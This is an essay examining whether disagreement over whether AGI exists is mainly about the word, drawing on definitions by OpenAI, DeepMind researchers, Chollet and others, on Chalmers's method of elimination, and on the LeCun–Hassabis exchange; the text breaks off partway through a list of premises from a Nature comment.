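# Is the Dispute over Whether AGI Exists a Matter of Definition, and Could AGI Be Given Version Numbers?

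## What "AGI" has meant and where its definitions differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad ability, usually measured against that of a human. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a few, such as playing chess. For most of the term's history, AGI was a distant goal, but some researchers now think it already exists. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to, with the release of a model called Astra. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term, has used Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

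People who know the same systems disagree about whether AGI exists. Is the dispute mainly about the word, or do the two sides believe different things about what the systems can do? And could numbered stages, such as AGI 0.0 and AGI 1.0, replace the yes-or-no question? Software developers give each release a version number so that users can tell releases apart and see which is newer. By custom, a number below 1.0 marks a product as unfinished, and a change in the first digit signals a bigger change than one after the point.

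### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Most of the paper concerns molecular manufacturing and the danger that rival states would feel pressure to strike first, and it presents AI as another route to an automated war economy. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He cared whether such systems could take a person's place, and added that they need not be "conscious".

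The people who spread the term did not know of his paper. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He had reasons to avoid "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", a poor description of a program that beats chess champions, and philosophers already knew "strong AI" as John Searle's label for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. (The dates are a little uncertain. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring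 Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, put the coinage in 2001.)

The term "AGI" was meant to contrast with narrow AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to projects like Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, and had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. On either account, researchers used the term to identify with a goal, and it did not need a precise definition while no system was close to reaching that goal.

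### The choices on which definitions differ

A much-quoted definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions differ from it on nearly every point.

The word "work" on its face includes plumbing and nursing, and early descriptions of a general machine did include physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robotics turned out to be much harder than chess, and according to Mitchell, common definitions then dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition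 of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". This is a large concession, because a system could fully meet that standard and still fail Minsky's by being unable to grease a car.

"Economically valuable" also restricts which tasks count. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, points out that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear price. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence much more broadly, and without reference to humans, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their range included every environment that a computer could in principle calculate.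 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that nothing with finite resources could do well across such a range. The objection seems right if the definition sets a threshold to be reached, but it is weaker if the definition is a scale on which any agent gets some score.

Someone has to list the tasks before anyone can judge whether a system can do "most" of them. Morris and colleagues do not set a percentage, though they expect it to be very high but below 100. The list matters at least as much as the percentage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that anyone who defines AGI by performance can enlarge or shrink the set of tasks after seeing the results, and that the party claiming success often chooses the set.

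A definition that uses "outperform" sets the bar above human level, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require only that a system "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A high enough bar describes superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects. Morris and colleagues use that term only for a system that beats every human at a wide range of tasks. In practice, people don't always keep the two ideas separate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he calls superintelligence. If he is right, some people who deny that AGI exists mean that superintelligence doesn't exist, and hardly anyone claims that it does.

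The charter does not specify which "humans" it means, and the proposed answers differ more than they appear to. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent" at a task when it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Burnell and colleagues, at the same company and with some of the same authors, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, whether or not they have the skill. A system that writes clumsy Portuguese, for example, does better than the median adult in most countries, who cannot write Portuguese, but worse than the median Brazilian. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets the much harder standard of automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months.

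All these definitions concern what a system can do, but François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, thinks the essential thing is how efficiently it learns. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems played a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, a performance test would give them the same mark, but Chollet would rank the fast learner far higher. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, treat the difference between doing and learning as one of the two main axes on which definitions vary, the other being the scope of the tasks. Some definitions cover both doing and learning. Morris and colleagues include learning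 new skills among the tasks a general system must perform, and Goertzel and Pennachin's book had already described AGI as able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about".

Definitions also differ on whether AGI requires only ability or must also have an effect on the world. Morris and colleagues want ability alone to count, since law, ethics or public reluctance could keep a capable system out of use. Others look at effects. METR's briefing mentions definitions based on $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10%, and the essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts how Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The same essay quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", which means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial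 revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. Profits and growth are easier to observe than intelligence, but they are imprecise measures of it, because a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product and a licensing rule might keep a general system out of use.

Many definitions omit the remaining condition, "highly autonomous". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that these definitions therefore do not settle whether expert work counts if the system can do it only when a skilled person sets up the task, prompts it and checks the output. In practice, people count it. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone, because people may choose to limit the autonomy of a very capable system.

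The charter doesn't mention consciousness, and few technical definitions require it. Gubrud excluded it in 1997. Morris and colleagues exclude it because there is no scientific consensus on how to detect it. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge a case for a third axis, running from observable capability to subjective understanding, but set it aside as untestable. The requirement persists outside the technical literature. Agüera y Arcas says that some people who ask about AGI want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul, which a benchmark score can't tell them.

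In *Our principles*, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman (2026) restated the company's mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he did not define the term.

### Generality and performance

Much of the confusion comes from treating a system's generality and its performance as the same thing. Musser uses two examples to separate them. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but hardly any generality, because it multiplies faster and more reliably than any person and can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were general but performed poorly. They would attempt a poem, a recipe, a translation or a sum, and were often bad at all of them.

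Morris and colleagues build a grid on these two dimensions, with performance as depth and generality as breadth. They do not count a calculator as AI, so their superhuman narrow systems are programs such as Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They class the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but place it at a low level of performance. The grid helps to locate a dispute over how well a general system must perform to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI because the G stands for "general". Morris and colleagues replied that a system which writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough at those tasks for them to count towards its generality. The two sides could agree on every answer that ChatGPT got wrong and still disagree about whether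 it was AGI.

The two dimensions are not quite independent, although Musser describes them that way. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level, so a system's breadth depends on the target. An early chatbot is very general if the target is a tolerable attempt, but rather narrow if the target is work that a professional would sign. Breadth also comes in degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general" as too crude and proposed five levels of generality instead.

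Complete generality may not exist. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists, good at the tasks that evolution made important and blind to the rest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The reply is that nobody has enough of these. Even if the argument that humans are specialists succeeds, it weakens the term "AGI" less than it seems to, because Goertzel had already granted that no real intelligence will be totally general and that some are still more general than others. Most people want to know whether a machine has roughly the range of abilities that a person has.

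### Jagged profiles

Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one set of mental tests tend to do well on others. They disagree about why, and some, like Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubt that the tests capture any general intelligence. Still, the pattern lets us make rough guesses about a person's other abilities from a few results. Someone who passes the bar exam, for example, can probably also remember yesterday's meeting. Such guesses often fail for machines, and Mitchell warns against interpreting a model's exam score as we would a person's.

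A system whose abilities are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others is usually said to have a jagged profile. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten mental abilities, each worth ten points, with a total of 100 meaning AGI. GPT-5, from 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57, against 27 for GPT-4 two years earlier. Those scores are now out of date, but the unevenness has persisted. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that the systems it covers differ in overall level but have much the same profile, so the better ones are not much more even. Language and factual memory are among their strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of objects are among their weakest.

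A system with a jagged ability profile can meet some definitions of AGI before others. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including reasoning, learning and social cognition. A system might beat 99% of adults at two of the ten, beat the median adult at six more, and fall below the median at learning and social cognition. Anyone who defines AGI as beating the typical adult in most faculties should say that it has arrived, while anyone who requires all ten has to wait until the system improves at the last two. Someone who follows Chollet will focus on learning and may be unimpressed by the rest. Someone who defines AGI by its economic effects must first find out how many jobs depend on the two weak faculties. If the system's abilities were perfectly even, it would meet the "most" and "all" definitions at the same time, and the main question left would be what level of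 ability to require.

The dips are also hard for users to see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can have the same effect. Two people who use the same model for a month on different work may therefore form opposite opinions of it, with each being right about the tasks they tried. To resolve their disagreement, they would have to compare their experiences as well as agree on a definition.

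## How to tell a dispute about a word from a dispute about facts

Two people who compare their experiences of a model may find that they expect exactly the same of it and disagree only about what to call it. The philosopher William James gave a well-known example of such a quarrel. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk is always between them. The people quarrelling all know where the man and the squirrel have been, but they disagree about whether the man has gone round the squirrel. He has if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it, because the squirrel keeps facing him.

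David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), develops a general account from the squirrel example. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word in the sentence means. If they also disagree about something else that bears on the sentence, the dispute is only partly verbal. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another, depending on what each pair already agrees about. So we have to judge disputes over "AGI exists" case by case.

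### Barring the word

The obvious remedy is to make everyone define their terms, but many words have no clear definition, and people who use them perfectly well often can't say what they mean. Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination", which does without definitions:

1. Bar the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is part of the original one.
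3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was verbal.

Suppose two people disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. Without using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to state their disagreement without the word "planet", since they probably agree about its size and orbit.

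The leftover disagreement must be "part of" the original one, which means roughly that if the parties came to agree on the leftover sentence, whether as true or as false, they would also agree on the original one if they were reasonable. Chalmers excludes cases where the first agreement leads to the second only by settling how to use the word. For example, if both sides came to believe that astronomers should use whichever terms are most useful to science, they might agree about Pluto, but only because they had agreed on how to use "planet". He also allows an exception for words so basic that nothing can replace them, as "good" might be in a language with no other moral terms. "AGI" is clearly not that basic, because we can list tasks, error rates and learning times without it.

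Three years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) had recommended much the same thing, naming it after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Once they stop using the word "sound", Albert is talking about vibrations in the air and Barry about someone's experience of hearing, so they don't disagree. But if one of them expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and the other doesn't, they disagree about what will happen, and they might overlook this if both simply called him "human". Yudkowsky also applied the game to AI. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say that we'd have artificial intelligence within thirty years, and that they would congratulate each other on agreeing, but he thought they might turn out to disagree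 if they had to describe what they expected to see.

Two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI could apply this procedure by giving up the word "AGI", along with "general", "human-level" and "intelligent", which would bring back the same problem. They would then discuss specific cases, such as whether the model could keep a small firm's accounts for a year with nobody checking. If one says yes and the other expects it to lose track of the invoices, they disagree about a fact and can test it. If they agree on a hundred such cases, their remaining disagreement is about the word.

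When each side already has a definition, Chalmers suggests a shortcut called the subscript gambit. Suppose AGI₁ is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and AGI₂ is one that learns new skills as efficiently as a person does. The parties can now ask whether AGI₁ exists, whether AGI₂ exists and how either would affect employment. Even if they agree on all of this, one of them may still insist that AGI₂ is *real* AGI. Chalmers thinks this remaining question matters only if we care about the word itself. He would rather ask what purpose we want a concept to serve, and then which of the candidates can serve it.

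The method can show that a factual disagreement exists, but not how much of the original dispute came from it. It also requires people to say in advance what they expect, and many opinions about AGI are too vague for that. But if someone cannot name any task on which their view would change what they expect, that is still informative.

### When the word is worth arguing over

A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers gives the examples of contracts, laws and loaded words such as "torture". If a contract says that something happens when AGI arrives, as one between Microsoft and OpenAI did, a great deal of money can depend on what "AGI" means.

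Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, go further and argue that people often have such disputes without noticing. Imagine a party where everyone can see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and a guest replies, "Feynman is tall." The visitor learns something about how people there use the word, but nothing about Feynman's height. If another guest objects, the two guests disagree about local usage, a factual matter they could look into. Now suppose Oscar and Callie are cooking for the party and have both tasted the chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. It may have tasted equally hot to both, and no local rule fixes how hot a "spicy" chili must be. Each is urging the other to adopt their threshold for calling chili spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic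 negotiation, and consider it a real disagreement because Oscar and Callie can't both have their way about how to use the word. It may also be worth having, if their answer decides whether they warn the guests.

Arguments about AGI can be about how the term is used or how it should be used. One could investigate what OpenAI meant by the term in its charter by reading documents and asking people. When people argue about what the term should mean, they are negotiating, and they bring their views about what deserves attention. Someone who insists that AGI must be able to do physical work may know that most companies leave this out of their definitions, but think that omitting it makes people underrate how much machines still can't do.

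A heated argument over the word "AGI" doesn't necessarily reflect a disagreement about values. Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations, or disputes over how a word should be used, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right, at least for AGI. Members of a standards committee could argue over the term for a week even if they shared the same values, and two people who use it identically could disagree bitterly about whether anyone should build AGI.

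Some disputes over usage go on for centuries. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why people never stop arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy. Each has supporters who call it the true champion, and they disagree about how to judge the game as well as who is winning. Telling them that "champion" has several meanings doesn't end the argument, because each side thinks its own meaning is the right one.

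"AGI" has most of the features that Gallie lists. It names an achievement that people value, and the achievement has many parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. What counts as an impressive example changes unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the word also know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use. But Gallie saw that a term that runs two ideas together could have these features too, so he added two more conditions. Everyone must accept the authority of an original example that they are trying to live up to, and the competition between uses must plausibly help to sustain or improve the achievement. AGI fits the first condition poorly. The original example would presumably be the human mind, but Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention humans, and LeCun thinks that copying them is the wrong aim. It also isn't obvious that arguing over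 the label has improved anyone's AI. If AGI were essentially contested, the subscript gambit would fail, because people offered AGI₁ and AGI₂ would keep fighting over which deserved the name. Some surely would, but many engineers would probably accept two names.

### LeCun and Hassabis without "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disagreed about the word "general". According to The Decoder's news report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that humans are specialists who have the illusion of being general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

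We can test whether he was right by restating each man's claim without the words "general" and "universal". LeCun claimed that people, with the time and memory they actually have, can learn to do only a tiny share of all possible tasks well, mostly those evolution prepared them for. Hassabis claimed that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because it is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised mathematical model of a computer.

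These claims are compatible, since one is about limited resources and the other about unlimited ones. Each side also concedes much of what the other says. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, referring to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single method of learning is best for every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues, writing with LeCun, doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines but grant it for the sake of argument. LeCun said that we "suck" at chess because we lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis agreed that Magnus Carlsen has limited memory and time, but found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, let alone invent the game.

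They may still disagree about how much a brain can adapt in practice. LeCun has elsewhere imagined a device that shuffles the signals from the eye into a fixed but random order before they reach the brain. He is certain that someone who wore it from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people do, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours and the device would separate neighbouring points in the image. That is a factual prediction, but nothing in Hassabis's reply commits him to the opposite one, and neither man named a task that one thinks people could learn in a lifetime and the other thinks they couldn't. Until someone does, "extremely general" and "an illusion" seem to express different attitudes to the same facts.

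They do disagree about the prospects of AI. LeCun told the podcast that language models, which break the world into tokens and predict them, will not lead to human-level AI. Hassabis described both the brain and today's large models as approximate Turing machines, so he sees no barrier to the models in principle. But their disagreement is narrower than their tone suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and later said that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. LeCun was further from another DeepMind researcher, Adam Brown, who argued that simple next-token prediction, scaled up enough, can produce something people recognise as understanding.

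They also disagree about timing. LeCun called people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, had said that same December that a "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, might arrive as early as 2028. These forecasts are hard to compare because Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than the one LeCun seems to have had in mind. The two sides hardly differ on the eventual outcome. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, records that LeCun expects machines to eventually overtake people at everything they use their intelligence for. One participant remarks that most people would call that AGI. Another describes a reasonable position close to LeCun's, which is simply to dislike the term and say "human-level AI" instead.

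By Chalmers's condition, the original dispute probably wasn't even partly factual. If LeCun and Hassabis came to agree about what language models can do and when, they could still disagree about whether human intelligence is "general". Their factual dispute is separate from the verbal one. So LeCun described the argument they had accurately, and they can still argue about the more important question of which methods will work without using the word.

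### A new name for the goal

Two months later Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues proposed that the field replace AGI, both the term and the goal, with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. It needn't be good at everything at once, and they would rather have separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry.

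They anticipate the objection that this is mere semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, because a mistaken idea of generality makes it harder to see how one might build such a system and tempts people to aim only at imitating humans. This is an explicit case of what Plunkett and Sundell describe. The proposal is about how we should use words, and the argument for it is about what would happen if researchers adopted it.

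The elimination test helps sort the objections that Goldfeder and colleagues raise against existing definitions. They require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they list seven entries that fail, with OpenAI's charter definition appearing twice. Four of the seven fail on consistency, mostly because the definition is called general but covers only human abilities or valuable work. That objection is only about the name. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human breadth", the objection would disappear and every score in their paper would stay the same. Objections about feasibility and assessability are more serious, because a new name wouldn't make an impossible goal feasible or an endless list of tasks assessable.

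SAI itself has some trouble with the second of these. Its definition depends on which tasks outside the human range have "utility", a term the paper doesn't define, though it mentions economic value and social agreement as options. The abstract refers to exceeding humans at anything *important* we can do, but the formal definition says any task, which is a far higher bar. Speed of learning is measurable on a given task, but someone must still choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results in order to rank two systems. The argument about which tasks count, familiar from AGI, would start again. Yudkowsky had warned his readers not to invent a new word to replace the one they had given up.

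The paper also makes claims that don't depend on any definition. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports, it argues that errors in models which write one token at a time "diverge exponentially" as the output gets longer. A slide from a 2024 lecture by LeCun has the formula. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

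P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will get a hundred-step answer right about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step answer only about four times in 100,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one wrong step ruins the answer, so it does not apply to a model that notices and repairs its mistakes. Anyone can test how quickly a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer, and the findings will be the same whatever we call the goal.

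### A word that works from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, has a plausible explanation for why the word "AGI" was useful for twenty years but now causes so much trouble. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. When every existing program was narrow, the cloud was so far off that people could understand one another without specifying which part of it they meant. She thinks that today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so it now matters which definition a speaker has in mind. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She attributes this to the fact that AI's abilities are uneven, which lets it meet some definitions long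 before others.

Toner concludes that we should drop the term "AGI" and say what we mean instead. She suggests that people who expect AGI to change everything name the change and its cause. They might mean AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off very rapid progress, AI that adapts as well as people do, which could permanently destroy jobs, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. People who only mean that AI has a long way to go can say so, or say "superintelligence", which she considers just as fuzzy but still far enough away to be useful.

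The milestones seem to meet Yudkowsky's standard, since each describes something one could observe. "Superintelligence" is a weaker suggestion because its definitions differ. Toner uses it to mean AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways, while Fortune explains it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Fortune also reports Sam Altman's remark that we are beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, so the term's vagueness may soon become a problem.

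A word can become more ambiguous as the thing it refers to gets closer, even if it had a meaning from the start. Today's confusion, which Toner pictures as a fuzzy cloud, therefore doesn't show that AGI never meant anything, and Toner says the term was once useful. LeCun's view that the concept makes "absolutely no sense" has to rest on his argument that human minds are specialised, because the current disagreement doesn't support it. Accepting Toner's picture doesn't require dropping the term either. People could keep "AGI" for listeners who need only a rough direction, and name a particular milestone when the details matter.

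### Is the disagreement itself evidence that AGI is near?

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on LessWrong, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Friends planning the holiday easily agree to buy plane tickets. They find out only as the trip approaches that one meant Brooklyn and another meant a particular Broadway show. The post concludes that we must be very close to AGI because people now argue about whether it has arrived.

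In the discussion below the post, a defender of the argument turns it into a formula using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let V be the probability of widespread contention if AGI has not arrived, divided by the probability of such contention if it has. Then

P(AGI given contention) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − P(AGI)) / P(AGI))

where P(AGI) is the prior, the probability one gave to AGI having arrived before considering the contention. Suppose that the prior is 0.1 and that contention is a fifth as likely without AGI as with it, so V is 0.2. The result is 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 9), or about 0.36. The contention has more than tripled the probability. Other inputs give very different results:

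| V | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on V. The defender assumes that V is small, arguing that people don't quarrel over a vague event until something close to it happens. But people can quarrel for other reasons, since companies gain from announcing AGI and critics gain from denying it. The defender therefore has to assume that the participants are rational. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were already claiming in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and anyone who thinks they were wrong has an example of contention without AGI, which is a reason to raise V. V could even exceed 1 if a true AGI would be so obvious that hardly anyone could deny it. Continuing disagreement would then be evidence that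 AGI has not arrived.

A sceptic in the same discussion parodies the argument by saying that people disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, so it must be upon us. The defender can answer that the prior for the Second Coming is much lower, which the formula allows for. The formula also counts only disagreement about whether an event has already happened as contention, not disagreement about what the event would look like.

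The sceptic's other objection is harder to answer. He takes AGI to involve AIs that build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a star, and other people's arguments about the word give him no reason to expect those soon. The defender replies that the formula concerns the average interpretation of "AGI", and that someone with an unusual interpretation must judge how far it is from the average. As the defender acknowledges, this works only if interpretations cluster around a single peak. If they form two clusters, say competence at desk work and the ability to learn as efficiently as a person, the average may fall between them, where hardly anybody's definition lies. People could then be arguing over whether AGI exists because machines have reached one cluster, even though they are nowhere near the other. The comparison with New York is misleading here because Brooklyn and Broadway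 are close together, while the definitions of AGI may be far apart.

Another comment in the discussion recommends asking when someone will build such structures, instead of asking about AGI, because the structures are easier to define without controversy. This is the elimination test again, and it greatly weakens the argument. An outsider who has never used the systems may learn from the dispute that something has changed, but someone who already knows what they can and can't do learns mainly how other people use the word.

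## The arguments that AGI already exists, and the replies

Since 2023 several writers have argued that AGI already exists. Each describes what models could do at the time and claims that this is enough to count as AGI. A critic can dispute either the description or the claim, and many dispute both without distinguishing them.

### Generality as the thing that matters

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, wrote in 2023 about ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

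1. A narrow system performs only the tasks that its engineers chose in advance and trained it for.
2. A system is generally intelligent if it also performs competently on tasks that its designers never envisaged.
3. Language models do this through in-context learning. Someone describes a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model carries it out without further training.
4. So language models are generally intelligent, and AGI exists.

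They concede that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compare them to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use. But it could follow loops and conditional instructions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer couldn't, and we now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers improved on almost everything about ENIAC except its generality.

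The comparison is too favorable to language models. A computer is general-purpose, in the exact sense of the term, if it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A slow computer takes longer to give the same answer, but a language model that multiplies two numbers wrongly won't necessarily get the right answer if we wait. It may therefore accept every task and still be unable to do many of them. Morris and colleagues had this in mind when they refused to count tasks that a model does unreliably.

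Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did claim that the models could do more than attempt tasks. They wrote that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, as long as the task can be put into language and the result can be measured. In 2023 that was an overstatement, if "competently" means well enough to rely on. They acknowledged that models which had passed law and medical exams were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. The claim is much easier to defend for the models of late 2026.

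Agüera y Arcas has since explained why he thinks generality came with language. He told Musser that a system can't predict the next word well without learning a great deal about the world. He suggests that language is therefore "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. But some people with brain damage lose language and can still do maths, play chess and compose music. He replies that models have no such division between language and reasoning, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. This may well explain the breadth of language models, but it doesn't establish how good they have to be to count as AGI.

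Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how they learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet, or to use vast computing power on the simplest query. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the good example of a teenager who learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions. But Bach asks for a system that has read far less than us and is "learning much better than us", a standard no human meets, so part of his objection is a demand for superintelligence. A more modest version, that AGI should learn new things about as quickly as a person does, is closer to Chollet's view and harder to dismiss.

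Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, makes the argument from generality with two premises, that the key word in the phrase is "general" and that language models are extremely general. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, by contrast, did only what their makers trained them for. Sloan, a novelist and programmer, dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that their model GPT-3 could take on many language tasks after seeing a few examples. He imagines going back to show those researchers the models of 2026, and has no doubt that they'd call them AGI. He suspects that they don't say so today because they expected AGI to change more than it has, and because a receding goal helps raise money. The industry would have to answer his next question, "what now?", if everyone declared AGI achieved.

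Another explanation is that researchers have now used these models for years and know their faults, which a visitor with a laptop could hide for an afternoon. The researchers' first reaction would show that the models are astonishing, which few people deny. Sloan's argument about the word "AGI" is stronger, because Goertzel and his friends chose it as a contrast to narrow AI, and Sloan is right if it is read that way.

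Sloan also proposes that "if you find yourself parsing different flavors of generality, it's AGI". Yet he has just distinguished two flavours himself. The models have an "immediate" generality, because they can respond to almost anything at once. A diligent human has an "eventual" generality, and may fail at first but keeps going until the job is done. This seems to be one of the more useful distinctions in the debate, and under his rule we would ignore it. An employer who wants someone to take over a project cares much more about eventual generality.

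### The standards we apply to people

In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego made a different argument in a comment article in Nature. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They were writing about the large language models of the time, and they argue from fairness:

1. Humans have general intelligence, though no human is infallible or can do everything.
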